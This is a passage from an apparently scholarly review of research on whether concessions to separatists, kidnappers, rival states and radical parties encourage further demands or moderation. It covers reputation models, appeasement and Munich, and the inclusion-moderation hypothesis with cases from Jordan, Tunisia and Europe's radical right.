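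Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) added laboratory experiments and histories of Indonesia and the Philippines. She argues that the Indonesian government fought in East Timor and Aceh to show the country's other minorities that they would suffer for trying to secede.

Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, found that many of the governments in Walter's data had conceded much more than she recorded. They listed 464 self-determination movements and coded concessions for a random sample. For the 51 movements in both data sets, Walter recorded no accommodation in 59 percent of cases, while Sambanis and his colleagues recorded none in 4 percent. For example, India had given the Nagas and the Tripuris their own states, and Eritrea had become independent. Even the Acehnese had benefited from Indonesia's decentralisation after 1999.

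Part of the gap comes from a generous definition of a concession. Sambanis and colleagues count a 1977 agreement to make Cyprus a federation, although nobody carried it out and a group watching from elsewhere might reasonably have ignored it. They therefore tried a stricter rule that counted concessions only if they were almost fully implemented, and autonomy only if it involved a major transfer of power. Even under that rule, only 16 percent of cases had no accommodation.

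These corrections remove Walter's main result. In her model, each additional ethnic group lowered the underlying score for accommodation by 0.10. The effect fell to 0.04 with the new coding and 0.01 with the strict coding, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving India out of Walter's original data also halved the effect and made it statistically insignificant. When Sambanis and colleagues ran a similar model on 101 movements from their own sample, governments with more ethnic groups conceded slightly more, if anything.

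The choice of movements also matters. About 55 percent of the movements on the list Walter drew from had been violent at some point, compared with about 30 percent on the longer list for the same period. A sample with too many wars may not be a good guide to how governments treat separatists who campaign peacefully.

Sambanis and colleagues think the number of ethnic groups is a poor measure of governments' concern about precedent, but they don't conclude that governments ignore it. Fighting one challenger uses resources that a government may need against the next, and a strong group learns very little from a weak one's defeat. Legal status can also limit a precedent. Puerto Rico is an unincorporated territory of the United States, so its independence would not necessarily help a separatist in Texas or Alaska.

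### Who rebels after a concession

Whether other groups imitate is a separate question from whether governments act on the fear that they will. Walter (2006), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, found that ethnic groups from 1940 to 2000 were significantly more likely to seek self-determination if their government had already made concessions to another group. Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, found no violent imitation after territorial concessions.

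Bormann and Savun (2018), in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, suggest that whether concessions encourage other challengers depends on which groups are watching and what they see. Other groups learn that fighting works if the government concedes to a group that has fought, and that protest works if it concedes to one that has protested. Groups that already have a reasonable share also have less reason to risk a war for more.

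They tested this on 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013, using the Ethnic Power Relations data. The outcome they measured was the start of a war over territory with at least 25 deaths, after two years without fighting. They assumed that the effect of a concession on other groups halves every three years.

A grant of autonomy after fighting raised the risk of a new territorial war by more than 2.5 percentage points in the following year, but only among groups that had neither autonomy nor a place in government. This effect had almost disappeared after ten years. Power sharing after fighting raised the risk among excluded groups by almost two points. These are large increases, because excluded groups in the earlier version of these data began a conflict in only about 0.7 percent of years, but the great majority of excluded groups still did not start one after a concession.

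Concessions made before any fighting had no clear effect on later wars, but the estimates are imprecise. For autonomy, the difference between peaceful and post-war concessions is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Governments may also concede peacefully mainly where rebellion was unlikely anyway.

Forsberg's study covered 1989 to 2004, which helps explain why she found no evidence that concessions encourage other challengers. In Bormann and Savun's data, autonomy set off further wars mostly before 1990. Forsberg also averaged over all groups, including those with little to gain by rebelling. Walter's data came from a project on minorities at risk, many of them excluded, so imitation should have been easier to find there.

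When rebels won outright, other groups became less likely to rebel. But when a government defeated a rebel group and then gave it autonomy, the risk that other groups would rebel rose sharply. Governments grant autonomy to prevent the defeated group from fighting again, and this may well work, but it also suggests to other groups that they can gain from rebelling even if they lose.

A series of secessions can also have causes other than a government's reputation for giving way. Lacroix, Mitchener and Oosterlinck (2026) study the slaveholding states that left the United States in the 1860s, and argue that one secession leads to others only when there are economies of scale as well as uncertainty. When a larger breakaway union offers its members advantages, each departure makes the next more attractive, even if nobody has learned anything about the government's resolve.

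The fear that concessions will encourage other challengers is a weaker reason for a government to exclude a group if exclusion is what leads those challengers to fight. If the danger comes mainly from groups that still have no share of power, the government can refuse everyone, or it can give the likely imitators a share before they fight. Giving them a share has its own risk, since Wimmer and colleagues found more infighting where more groups shared power.

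### Rewards for attacking civilians

Concessions after a war usually reflect many things besides violence, including the rebels' popularity and the justice of their claim. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, examined violence more closely, using monthly data on negotiations and concessions in African civil wars. Rebel groups were more likely to get a place at the talks, and received more concessions, when they carried out more terrorist attacks. Thomas counted invitations to negotiate as well as concessions, whereas earlier studies had concluded that terrorism fails because it doesn't win concessions.

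Governments seem to concede more to violent groups only up to a point. Good Authority's *Debating the benefits of rebel brutality* describes research in which formal concessions became more likely as rebels killed more civilians, up to about 400 deaths a month. Beyond that, concessions became less likely, but perhaps only because the rebels more often won. Stronger groups can usually kill more people and demand more in negotiations, so neither finding proves that the attacks themselves led to concessions. A group deciding what to do next may not separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the attackers' strength.

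In *Actually sometimes terrorism does work*, Thomas advises governments to protect civilians, so that attacks are harder, and to make concessions to civilians or to more moderate armed groups. Such concessions give the population something it wants without giving credit to the group that killed for it.

Ransom is a simpler case because the kidnappers' price has little to do with anyone's rights. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, compared sets of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' negotiating successes led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and 26 to 57 percent more from 1978 to 2013.

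Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, found little evidence in 2018 that America's policy of making no concessions deters kidnappings of Americans. Ransom payments may still encourage kidnapping in general, even if refusing to pay does little to protect a country's own citizens. Kidnappers often take whichever foreigner they can reach, and a ransom from one government can fund an operation that captures another country's citizens. Unlike a challenger in the chain-store game, a kidnapper may not know exactly which defender it faces.

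### The members who refuse the deal

Violence can also rise after a concession without any new group joining. In *Conciliation, Counterterrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2005) models a movement of moderates and extremists in which only the moderates accept the government's offer. The organisation loses members, but the extremists now control what is left and no longer have to restrain themselves to keep the moderates from leaving.

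A hypothetical movement has 800 moderates and 200 extremists, and puts 15 percent of its effort into attacks, which produces 150 units of violence a year. If the moderates settle and the remaining 200 members put 90 percent of their effort into attacks, violence rises to 180 units a year, even though the movement has lost four-fifths of its members.

A government may still gain from concessions, because in Bueno de Mesquita's model the moderates help it fight their former comrades, whom they know well. Suppose this help raises the government's chance of destroying the organisation from 5 percent a year to 25 percent. The campaign then lasts four years on average instead of twenty, and expected total violence falls from 3,000 units to 720. If the moderates can't or won't help, the total rises to 3,600.

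The government's need for the moderates' help also makes its promise more credible. If it took back the concession after they stopped fighting, they would stop helping, and it would face the extremists without them. This partly solves the commitment problem, but only while the extremists remain dangerous, because after that the government no longer needs the moderates' help.

The model implies that the number of attacks in the following year is a poor measure of a concession. A rise might mean that other groups have learned that violence wins concessions, but it might also come from a smaller group that kept fighting after the concession and is on its way to defeat. To tell which, a government has to find out who is carrying out the attacks.

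### Granting a claim without paying for violence

In the 1950s, several largely peaceful movements in India demanded states for people who shared a language. Jawaharlal Nehru's government made concessions only to moderates who rejected violence. More groups then made similar demands, but no organised armed conflict followed. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party, and violent autonomy movements spread across the north-east. In 1989 a Bodo rebel leader there said that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force". He listed three movements that had won agreements by fighting.

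Bormann and Savun use this history to support their distinction between peaceful and violent challengers. Evidence from one country can't prove that the distinction holds, and the north-east differed from the rest of India in other ways. But both governments set a precedent by making concessions. Under Nehru, other groups could seek concessions by organising voters, whereas under Gandhi they had more reason to organise fighters.

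A government can make this distinction explicit by stating who qualifies for a share, such as any region where a large majority speaks its own language and votes for autonomy. Similar groups can then claim the same terms without violence, and attacking gains them nothing extra. The government will probably have to make more concessions than if it dealt only with the groups that frightened it. The number of separatist movements in India rose from 9 at independence to 22 in 2012, according to Sambanis and colleagues, although their count doesn't show how many of the new movements were copying earlier successes.

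Fearon, in *Separatist Wars Partition and World Order*, doubts that a rule giving every nation a state could settle matters for good. He argues that nations are made, partly in response to what the major powers reward, so such a rule would encourage people to form new nations. He also objects to deciding case by case which countries to divide, because this would weaken an understanding among the major powers that none of them will change borders by force. His argument concerns independence and applies less to autonomy or cabinet seats, which leave borders unchanged.

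Governments usually have some time to grant a claim before anyone fights for it. In data from Sambanis and colleagues, most violent movements began peacefully, and violence took more than six years on average to appear. A government that refuses throughout that period and concedes only after the first attacks teaches other groups that peaceful demands don't win concessions.

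## Appeasement and the rival who asks again

A rival that wins a concession may come back for more, even if no other group is watching. Since the 1930s, "appeasement" has usually been a pejorative term for giving way to such a rival. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, defines it more neutrally as making unilateral concessions to an actual or potential challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. The historian Paul Kennedy uses the word for settling any quarrel by admitting grievances and satisfying them through negotiation and compromise. His definition covers much ordinary diplomacy, so successful examples are easy to find.

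After a concession, the rival may conclude, as onlookers might, that the other side gives way easily. A concession can also backfire by making the rival stronger, which is the danger Paine found in sharing ministries and army commands with an opposition. Ceding a mountain pass makes the rival more dangerous even if it respects the other side as much as before, whereas an apology may look weak but doesn't increase the rival's military strength.

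### A slice at a time

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models concessions that strengthen a rival. Two states divide a territory each year, and each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much land it held the year before. Each year the rival announces a new division, and the defender either accepts it or starts a war. The winner keeps all the territory permanently.

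Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, both start with half, and the defender values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. Holding the whole territory forever is then worth ten times as much as holding it for one year. If a war costs the defender the value of holding the whole territory for one year, fighting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 times that value.

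Now the rival demands 1 percent of the territory. The defender can give it up, enjoy the remaining 0.49 for a year, and still have the option of a war worth 3.9 next year. Discounted to 90 percent of its value, that war is worth 3.51 today, so conceding is also worth 4 (0.49 plus 3.51), and the defender gives up the land. The same arithmetic applies to the next 1 percent, and within fifty years the defender has nothing left. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a phrase he takes from Thomas Schelling.

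The defender resists more because the land affects its future strength. If territory had no military value, the rival in this example could take 10 percent at once but would then have to stop.

The demands also stop if land has only a modest effect on the odds. Suppose that losing 10 points of territory lowers the defender's chance of winning by 5 points, and that the defender still has a 40 percent chance when it is down to 30 percent of the land. Fighting is then worth 4 − 1 = 3, the same as its remaining land, so it would fight over any further demand and the rival demands no more. But if small gains shift the odds sharply, the state that starts well ahead ends up with all or nearly all of the land.

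In all these cases the rival avoids war by asking for little enough each time. It can't do this when one small piece of land, such as a fortified ridge or the far bank of a river, greatly changes the odds of winning a war. Suppose the rival holds half the territory but would win a war 65 percent of the time, and so prefers war to the current border. The next 1 percent of the territory contains the defender's forts, and taking it would raise the rival's chance of winning to 90 percent.

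Fighting now is worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 to the defender. Conceding is worth only about 0.5, because a war next year would gain it nothing. So the two states fight over 1 percent of the land. Both would do better if the rival could bind itself not to use the forts, but the same commitment problem prevents this. Fearon gives the Golan Heights as an example of strategic territory.

### When the rival's aims are unclear

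In Fearon's model, the defender knows that the rival will take whatever it safely can. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) considers a declining state that doesn't know how much a rising state wants. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight. If the rising state's aims are unlimited, the declining state would rather fight, and it should do so soon because it is getting weaker.

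Suppose fighting now is worth 50 to the declining state and fighting next year is worth 35. A rival with limited aims will accept a concession that leaves the declining state with 80, and ask for nothing more. A rival with unlimited aims will take the concession and demand more next year, and the declining state will then fight. Conceding is better if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival's aims are limited.

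If the concession includes the declining state's best fortifications, fighting next year may be worth only 20 to that state. Conceding is then reasonable only if the chance that the rival's aims are limited is more than one in two. So it can be reasonable to offer a rival whose aims are uncertain something valuable with little military use, but unreasonable to offer it a smaller piece of land with a fortress on it.

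A concession of this kind is partly a test of whether the rival's aims are limited, so a later war doesn't prove that making it was a mistake. But the test works only if a rival with limited aims would behave differently from one with unlimited aims, and a patient conqueror can accept a concession and look satisfied for a few years.

### Saving strength for a graver threat

Treisman's argument for appeasement holds even when the defender knows the rival's aims. The chain-store game described earlier assumes that a defender can fight as often as it likes. Treisman instead assumes that its resources are limited, so each fight leaves the defender weaker for the next.

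Suppose two challengers decide in turn whether to stop paying the defender 3 each. A fight costs each side 2. A strong defender recovers the payment by fighting and so gains 1, while a weak one recovers nothing. A strong defender that has already fought once recovers only 1.5 the second time, which doesn't cover the cost. If it fights the first challenger, the second knows it won't fight again and stops paying too, leaving the defender with a total of 1.

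If the strong defender gives way to the first challenger, it can still credibly threaten the second. Giving way reveals no weakness, because a strong defender would do it too. The second challenger keeps paying as long as it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the defender is strong, and the defender ends up with 3.

Fighting to build a reputation still makes sense in the model when the stakes are moderate and a fight uses few resources. But contrary to what many people would expect, the prospect of a more aggressive challenger later is a reason to appease the current one. Treisman finds the same advice in Machiavelli, who warned that those who yield to a threat will face further extortion, but added that a ruler with several enemies should give some of his possessions to one of them.

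Britain did something like this with the United States around 1900. In 1895 President Cleveland threatened to resist any British occupation of land disputed between Venezuela and British Guiana. A few years later the United States threatened to break a treaty with Britain and build a canal across Central America on its own. In 1902 President Roosevelt sent cavalry to the disputed border between Alaska and Canada. Britain agreed to arbitration over Venezuela, recognised the American right to build the canal, and more or less accepted the American position on Alaska.

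British governments were more worried about France and Russia, whose combined battle fleets were almost as large as the Royal Navy's. From 1899 they were also fighting the Boer War, which at its height tied down 300,000 troops in South Africa. The *Saturday Review* warned that perpetual surrender would only bring further demands. Yet in 1898, two years after Britain had backed down over Venezuela, French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan, the navy mobilised, and France withdrew.

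The United States did make further demands, but Stephen Rock, whose history of appeasement Treisman uses, found no evidence that Britain's concessions on one issue had made the United States harsher on another. The land and rights it gained were also of little use for attacking Britain. Although Americans were growing much stronger, they seem to have wanted control of their own region more than the destruction of the British Empire. Britain's concessions therefore avoided most of the dangers in Fearon's and Powell's models.

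Treisman contrasts this with Spain under Philip IV, whose ministers thought that any defeat would start the collapse of the whole monarchy. Spain fought in Bohemia, the Netherlands and Italy partly to preserve its reputation. Its campaigns in Italy took money from its army in the Netherlands, which received 39 million florins in 1621–25 but only 29 million in the next five years. The Dutch then captured the Spanish treasure fleet, several towns and part of Brazil. In 1640 Catalonia and Portugal revolted, largely over the demands the crown had made on them to pay for the wars.

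Treisman offers these cases as illustrations and doesn't claim that they test his theory. Plagues and economic depression also weakened Spain, and France might have withdrawn from Fashoda whatever Britain had done about Venezuela.

### Munich

At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could annex the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Germany occupied Prague the following March and invaded Poland in September 1939. Whether or not the bargain was wrong in principle, it failed to prevent a war and probably made the war harder to win.

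British leaders knew a good deal about their military position. *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022) describes a Cabinet meeting on 22 March 1938, ten days after Germany annexed Austria. The Chiefs of Staff had advised that Czechoslovakia was indefensible, and that Britain and its allies might liberate it in a long war, but German bombers would devastate British cities in the meantime. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain and Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax proposed pressing the Czechoslovak government to make concessions while Britain rearmed.

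One minister, unnamed in the minutes, accepted that Britain was badly short of aircraft and guns, but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" He thought that a Germany in control of central Europe might soon be able to win a long war. The discussion moved on to the modern aircraft that Britain would have in two years. But British intelligence had been reporting since late 1936 that the German army and air force were growing faster than Britain and its allies could match. The government didn't ask for a study of what Germany would gain by absorbing Czechoslovakia until 16 September, and the Chiefs of Staff didn't finish it before Munich.

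Germany gained a lot. The Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's mountain fortifications, and without them the rest of the country was very hard to defend. When Germany took the rest too, it acquired huge stocks of weapons and a thriving arms industry. France had five divisions for every German one on the western front in 1938, but only two and a half a year later. Germany went from three armoured divisions to six. Britain's air force grew by 91 percent between October 1938 and September 1939, while Germany's grew by 179 percent.

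Czechoslovakia was thus much like the strip of land with forts in Fearon's model, and Powell cites it as an example of bargaining over something that affects future power. Pischedda relies heavily on the historian Williamson Murray, who argues that Britain and France would have won a war in 1938 with much smaller losses. This is plausible but uncertain. Even Pischedda thinks a French offensive in 1938 was unlikely, and without one Germany could have concentrated on the Czechs. Britain also gained Hurricanes, Spitfires and better radar during the extra year of peace. But German bombers could have done little to exploit Britain's weakness in 1938, because their escort fighters couldn't reach Britain until Germany had conquered France or Belgium.

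Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected a confrontation, whereas the traditional account holds that Chamberlain naively believed he could satisfy Hitler. In Ripsman and Levy's account, British leaders thought that Germany was already ahead by 1936, that rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade, and that concessions would delay the war until then. In a variant of this argument, Christopher Layne holds that Chamberlain was buying time for Britain to become strong enough to deter a war altogether.

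Chamberlain's private letters support the view that he was buying time, since he stressed the need for military strength to his sisters as well as to the public. But the historian Tim Bouverie, in an interview with History Hit (2019), pointed out that when Halifax and others urged Chamberlain to speed up rearmament after Munich, he refused, saying he had brought back peace. This is strange if he thought he had bought a year to prepare. *When states appease* offers another motive: Chamberlain and his party wanted to spend money at home and had electoral reasons to do so. Appeasement allowed him to reduce the danger from Germany without giving up that spending.

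Pischedda accepts that Britain was trying to buy time and asks why it did so while it was falling further behind. His answer is "competition neglect", the habit of thinking about one's own future improvements and forgetting that a competitor will improve too. Film studios do this when they all release their biggest films on the same holiday weekend. The March meeting fits this explanation well, although ministers who dreaded bombing may also not have wanted to hear that waiting would make things worse.

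British leaders may have been both hopeful and cautious. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought it possible, but not certain, that Hitler meant to expand eastwards. Austria and the Sudetenland were largely German-speaking, so taking them was consistent with limited aims, whereas occupying Prague wasn't. A few days before the war, Halifax wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

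Powell's theory can justify making some concessions to find out what Hitler wanted, but this one is much harder to justify because it greatly reduced what Britain could expect from a later war. Treisman's argument doesn't justify it either. The Chiefs of Staff had warned in December 1937 that Britain couldn't fight Germany, Italy and Japan at the same time, which was a good reason to appease one of them, but Germany was the most dangerous of the three. In 1934 Chamberlain himself had argued unsuccessfully for spending less on defending the empire, and perhaps giving up the naval base at Singapore, to build an air force that could deter Hitler.

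### Does backing down invite the next demand?

Daryl Press (2005) doubts that leaders predict what an opponent will do from its record of backing down. He studied Europe in the 1930s and the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers did this. They paid more attention to the opponent's military power and to how much it had at stake. If Press is right, Munich did its damage mainly by making Germany stronger, though many people think it taught Hitler that Britain would never fight.

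Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that power and interests aren't really alternatives to reputation, because observers learn about a state's interests partly from its past actions. For example, a state that gave up one island without a fight may not care much about other islands. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, they also argue that sceptics have looked for reputation in a way that biases the result.

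The bias arises because a reputation has much of its effect before a crisis begins. Suppose ten governments want to challenge a state known for standing firm. Eight decide against it, and the other two want the prize so badly that they go ahead. A historian who reads the records of those two crises will find leaders discussing armies and interests but saying little about reputation, even though reputation prevented eight other crises.

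Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore examined which states became involved in later disputes, and found that past behaviour did matter. This may be partly because the weakness that makes a state back down also makes it a tempting target the next time. The effects of past behaviour and weakness are hard to separate statistically because the available measures of power are crude.

A critic replying in War on the Rocks pointed out that, before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein considered how the United States had behaved in earlier conflicts, believed it would attack him, and resisted anyway. This shows that a credible threat can fail, but backing down could still invite challenges.

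The disagreement has narrowed since then. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that reputations exist and attach to individual leaders as well as to states. A new leader may therefore escape some of the damage done by a predecessor who backed down. Paul Huth concluded in 1997 that a state's past actions are most likely to matter to the same adversary or within the same region. If so, the rival who has just received a concession is the one most likely to draw conclusions from it, though the American case shows that it need not conclude that the other side is weak.

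### Remembering the failures

The defence analyst Jeffrey Record thinks no historical event has influenced American decisions to use force since the Second World War more than the appeasement of Nazi Germany. Presidents from Truman (over Korea) to George W. Bush (over terrorism) have warned against repeating it. In *Review Essay*, DiMuccio (1998) complains that journalists, politicians and even many scholars base their view of appeasement on the 1930s and ignore serious research on it.

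People who judge appeasement by its famous cases will tend to overestimate how often it fails. Suppose governments make a hundred concessions and eighty satisfy the rival. Those eighty disputes end in border commissions and canal treaties that, like the Alaska boundary settlement, few people now remember or call appeasement. The other twenty are easier to remember because they may include the start of a world war.

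Appeasement's successes are also hard to count. A rival that stops asking after a concession may never have intended to fight, in which case the concession was unnecessary. We can't estimate how often this happens from Treisman's British examples, because he chose them to show that appeasement can work.

Munich shows how badly a concession can turn out when the rival's aims are very large and the land it receives makes it much stronger, but it can't show how common such rivals are or whether a concession with less military value would have failed as badly. It also provides no evidence about the opposite mistake of fighting a war that a modest concession would have prevented. A state that fights at once never finds out whether its rival would have stopped at the first demand, so such a war can look unavoidable even afterwards.

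## Whether taking part makes radical parties more moderate

A declining state in Powell's model makes a concession partly to find out how much its rival wants. Some political scientists think that a share of power can also change what a party wants. According to the *inclusion-moderation hypothesis*, radical groups become more moderate when they take part in politics alongside their rivals. A share granted today would then make the party less dangerous later, but if the hypothesis is wrong, the party may have more power to pursue the same aims.

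Schwedler (2011), in *Can Islamists Become Moderates?*, reviews research on Islamist parties, which base their plans for politics and society on Islam. She finds that scholars disagree about what moderation is. Some define it by a party's methods, requiring the party to reject violence and work through elections. Others define it by a party's aims, requiring the party to accept pluralism and the rights of people who disagree with it. Methods and aims don't always match, since a party can campaign peacefully to abolish elections or take up arms against a dictator in order to hold them. Schwedler adds that in studies of democratic transitions, "moderate" often means someone who doesn't threaten the people in power, so the radicals may be the ones who want democracy.

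### How taking part might change a party

A party that wants to win elections usually has to attract people outside its original following. Schwedler cites research on European socialist and Catholic parties, which entered politics expecting quick gains and ended up compromising on their original goals. But seeking votes can also discourage moderation. Akkerman, in *Walking Away from the Wild Side?*, observes that niche parties, which campaign mainly on one subject, tend to lose votes when they moderate. They have more reason to moderate if they want to join a government, because they then need partners as well as voters.

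Once in government, a party has to pass budgets and answer for the results. A legal party, including one formed by rebels under a peace deal, also has seats, salaries and offices that the state can take away. The risk of losing them gives it a reason to obey the rules even if it still dislikes them, but that reason disappears if the party becomes strong enough to break the rules safely.

Contact with rivals may affect a party's aims more directly. People who campaign together for fair elections or against torture may come to trust each other and to believe arguments they first used for tactical reasons.

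Finally, a party can become more moderate because its hardliners leave. Suppose 70 of its members score 5 on a ten-point scale of radicalism and the other 30 score 9, for an average of 6.2. If the 30 leave in protest at a coalition, the average falls to 5 without anyone changing their mind. The 30 hardliners are still in the country, and may now be in an organisation with nobody to restrain them, as in Bueno de Mesquita's model of concessions to terrorist movements.

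### Jordan, Yemen and Egypt

Islamist parties in Jordan and Yemen took part in elections in the 1990s. In *Faith in moderation*, Schwedler concludes that only the Jordanian party, the Islamic Action Front, became more moderate. By moderation she means becoming more open to other points of view, so a party can moderate and still be far from liberal. By the middle of the decade, the Front was working routinely with leftists and liberals. Yemen's Islah party as a whole made no similar change, although it had good reason to look for new allies after its partnership with the president's party began to deteriorate in 1994.

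Schwedler attributes the difference partly to how the parties made decisions. The Front's members argued at length about whether Islam allowed them to take part in pluralist politics. They then voted, and those who lost accepted the result. Islah was more divided and had no comparable debate. Janine Clark found limits even in Jordan, where Islamists cooperated with other parties in many areas but wouldn't negotiate over questions they thought Islamic law had already settled.

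Researchers disagree about which of the two parties moderated. Cavatorta and Merone's *Moderation through exclusion?* (2013) lists Islah among the parties that became more moderate through inclusion.

Carrie Wickham's study of Egypt's Wasat party, which Schwedler reviews, offers better evidence that people's aims can change. Activists who had left the Muslim Brotherhood over its goals and tactics founded the party in 1996. In the 1970s and 1980s its leaders had avoided the left, but by the 1990s they were cooperating with leftists and others on political reform. Wickham argues that positions they first adopted for tactical reasons became matters of principle.

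Wickham's most convincing evidence concerns two individuals whose views changed over several decades. The Wasat Party still wanted a political system based on Islamic law, and its platform avoided the word "democracy". The change also happened without full inclusion. The authorities refused the party a licence four times, according to Jadaliyya's *Al-Wasat Party*, and a court recognised it only in February 2011, a week after President Mubarak fell. Wickham thinks small openings can be enough, because they give Islamists a reason to work with other people.

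Schwedler doubts that "political learning", Wickham's term for this process, explains much. Two people can have the same experiences, and only one may become more moderate. People can also learn to be more radical, for example by dealing with a government that never intended to give up any power.

A party that has become more moderate may be unable to convince others that it has. Stathis Kalyvas compares Belgium's Catholic party in the 1880s with Algeria's Islamic Salvation Front in the early 1990s, whose moderates couldn't persuade others that they would behave moderately in power. He thinks the Catholics had an advantage in persuading others because the Church hierarchy could discipline them. Schwedler objects that he is comparing one church with an entire religion, and that other parties can be so distrustful that no promise would satisfy them.

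### What a moderate party gives up

In *Muslim Reformers in Iran and Turkey*, Tezcür warns that moderate methods may hold democracy back. He studied Iran's Reform Front and Turkey's Justice and Development Party when both faced unelected opponents who tried to block their reforms. A party that rules out strikes, street protests and other confrontation has fewer ways to make such opponents give in.

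In the basic bargaining example, the excluded party could hold out for a share of 0.2, but only 0.05 if caution halved its chance of winning. The party's moderation may make everyone safer, but it also helps the rulers keep nearly everything. An autocrat may therefore welcome an opposition party into parliament, and democrats should worry about its presence there for the same reason.

### Tunisia's excluded Islamists

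Tunisia's Ennahda party became more moderate while the state excluded it from politics. In the 1970s, the movement it grew out of wanted an Islamic state that would apply religious law to everyone. By the late 1980s, it had accepted elections, pluralism and Tunisia's relatively egalitarian family law of 1956. Governments banned the movement and imprisoned or exiled its leaders, except during brief openings in the 1980s. After the dictatorship fell in 2011, Ennahda won 89 of 217 seats in the country's first free election and formed a coalition with two centre-left parties.

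Ennahda may have accepted the family law only to get into politics. But Cavatorta and Merone point out that it didn't reverse its position when repression returned, even though appearing moderate no longer had any obvious benefit. This is reasonable evidence of sincerity, though leaders who expected the dictatorship to end one day might still have wanted a good reputation.

Cavatorta and Merone give more weight to rejection by Tunisian society than to repression in explaining why Ennahda became moderate. In the 1970s the state largely tolerated Islamist students, who argued with the left on university campuses and usually lost. The Islamists divided the world into belief and unbelief, which had little to do with the wages and working conditions that led to a general strike in 1978. To avoid becoming irrelevant, the movement's leaders developed ideas about class and democracy, and in 1981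 they founded a party. This looks much like the search for votes, except that the movement had no seats and was looking for any support at all.

Prison and exile had mixed effects on Ennahda. Its leader, Rachid Ghannouchi, wrote his main work on public freedoms in jail in the early 1980s. Some members met leftists in prison, and others lived in European democracies. But Islamists who suffered the same repression drew different conclusions, and many of the movement's ordinary supporters became more radical. Ghannouchi described repression as an interruption, and Cavatorta and Merone conclude that it "simply slowed" the movement's rethinking. In 2005 Ennahda allied with secular opponents of President Ben Ali, who was repressing them too.

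Omar Ashour's research on armed Islamists in Egypt and Algeria, also covered in Schwedler's review, suggests that repression can help end violence but isn't enough. The groups that gave up violence had also received inducements, had contact with outsiders, and had leaders with enough religious authority to justify the decision. Algeria's Armed Islamic Group faced heavy repression but had no such leaders, and its attempt to abandon violence failed.

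Blanc (2020), in *Ennahdha et les Salafistes*, also doubts that official inclusion explains Ennahda's moderation. He argues that the party moderated under pressure from both secular parties and the ultraconservative Salafis.

Tunisia shows that a party can moderate without receiving a share, but not that denying it a share is a good way to make it moderate. Ennahda also had an incentive that a permanently excluded party lacks, because changing its ideas might win over Tunisians who rejected them.

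### Europe's radical right

Western Europe's radical right parties campaign mainly against immigration. Other parties have treated some of them as possible partners and refused all cooperation with others. Refusing all cooperation is known as a *cordon sanitaire* or firewall. Researchers can compare the two groups, but since most of these parties already compete peacefully, the comparison is mainly about whether their aims become more moderate.

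Hjermitslev (2020) explains in *Mainstream Sell-Outs?* that the results conflict. In 2007 Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug studied ten anti-immigration parties. Those that other parties didn't ostracise became more moderate on a general left-right scale, while the ostracised parties stayed extreme. But Tjitske Akkerman and Matthijs Rooduijn looked specifically at immigration and integration policy in *Pariahs or partners?* (2015). They found that ostracised parties had changed little, while the others hadn't moderated and after 2000 had become just as radical as the ostracised ones.

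How party positions were measured may explain part of this. Van Spanje and van der Brug relied mainly on where voters placed each party, and Hjermitslev cites evidence that voters see coalition partners as more alike than they otherwise would. Voters tend to assume that a junior partner's views are close to the prime minister's, so a radical party may seem more moderate because of who it governs with. This can't be the whole explanation, because van Spanje and van der Brug got similar results when they used experts' ratings. A party can also move towards the centre on taxes and pensions, which affects its general score, without changing its position on immigrants.

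Akkerman, Sarah de Lange and Rooduijn similarly concluded in a 2016 book that radical right parties may behave more like other parties when they cooperate with them, but that their positions on their main issues stay just as extreme. Coalition bargaining helps explain why. If the mainstream party cares most about the economy and the radical party about immigration, each can give way on the issue it cares less about. Both benefit, but the radical party then has to compromise least on the aims that made people want to exclude it.

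Austria's Freedom Party moderated its positions to become an acceptable coalition partner and entered government in 2000. Many members disliked the change, and the party split in 2005. The leaders who wanted to stay in government left the party, which then became more radical again. The Swiss People's Party became more radical while in government, because Switzerland's frequent referendums let it campaign against its own government's policies.

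### Copying a party without admitting it

Mainstream parties can adopt a radical party's policies and still refuse to work with it. The radical party then gets some of what it wants but no offices and no direct control over later decisions. A coalition gives it offices, but not necessarily the policies.

Established parties might also take a radical party's voters by copying its policies. *How established parties reduce other parties' electoral support* (Van Spanje and De Graaf) finds that this happens mainly when they also ostracise the party they copy. Presumably, voters who care about the policy then prefer a party that can carry it out. Ostracism may have less effect where parties outside government still have influence. *Pariah parties* (van Spanje, 2009) found that ostracism reduced the vote for anti-immigration parties except in parliaments where the opposition had a lot of power.

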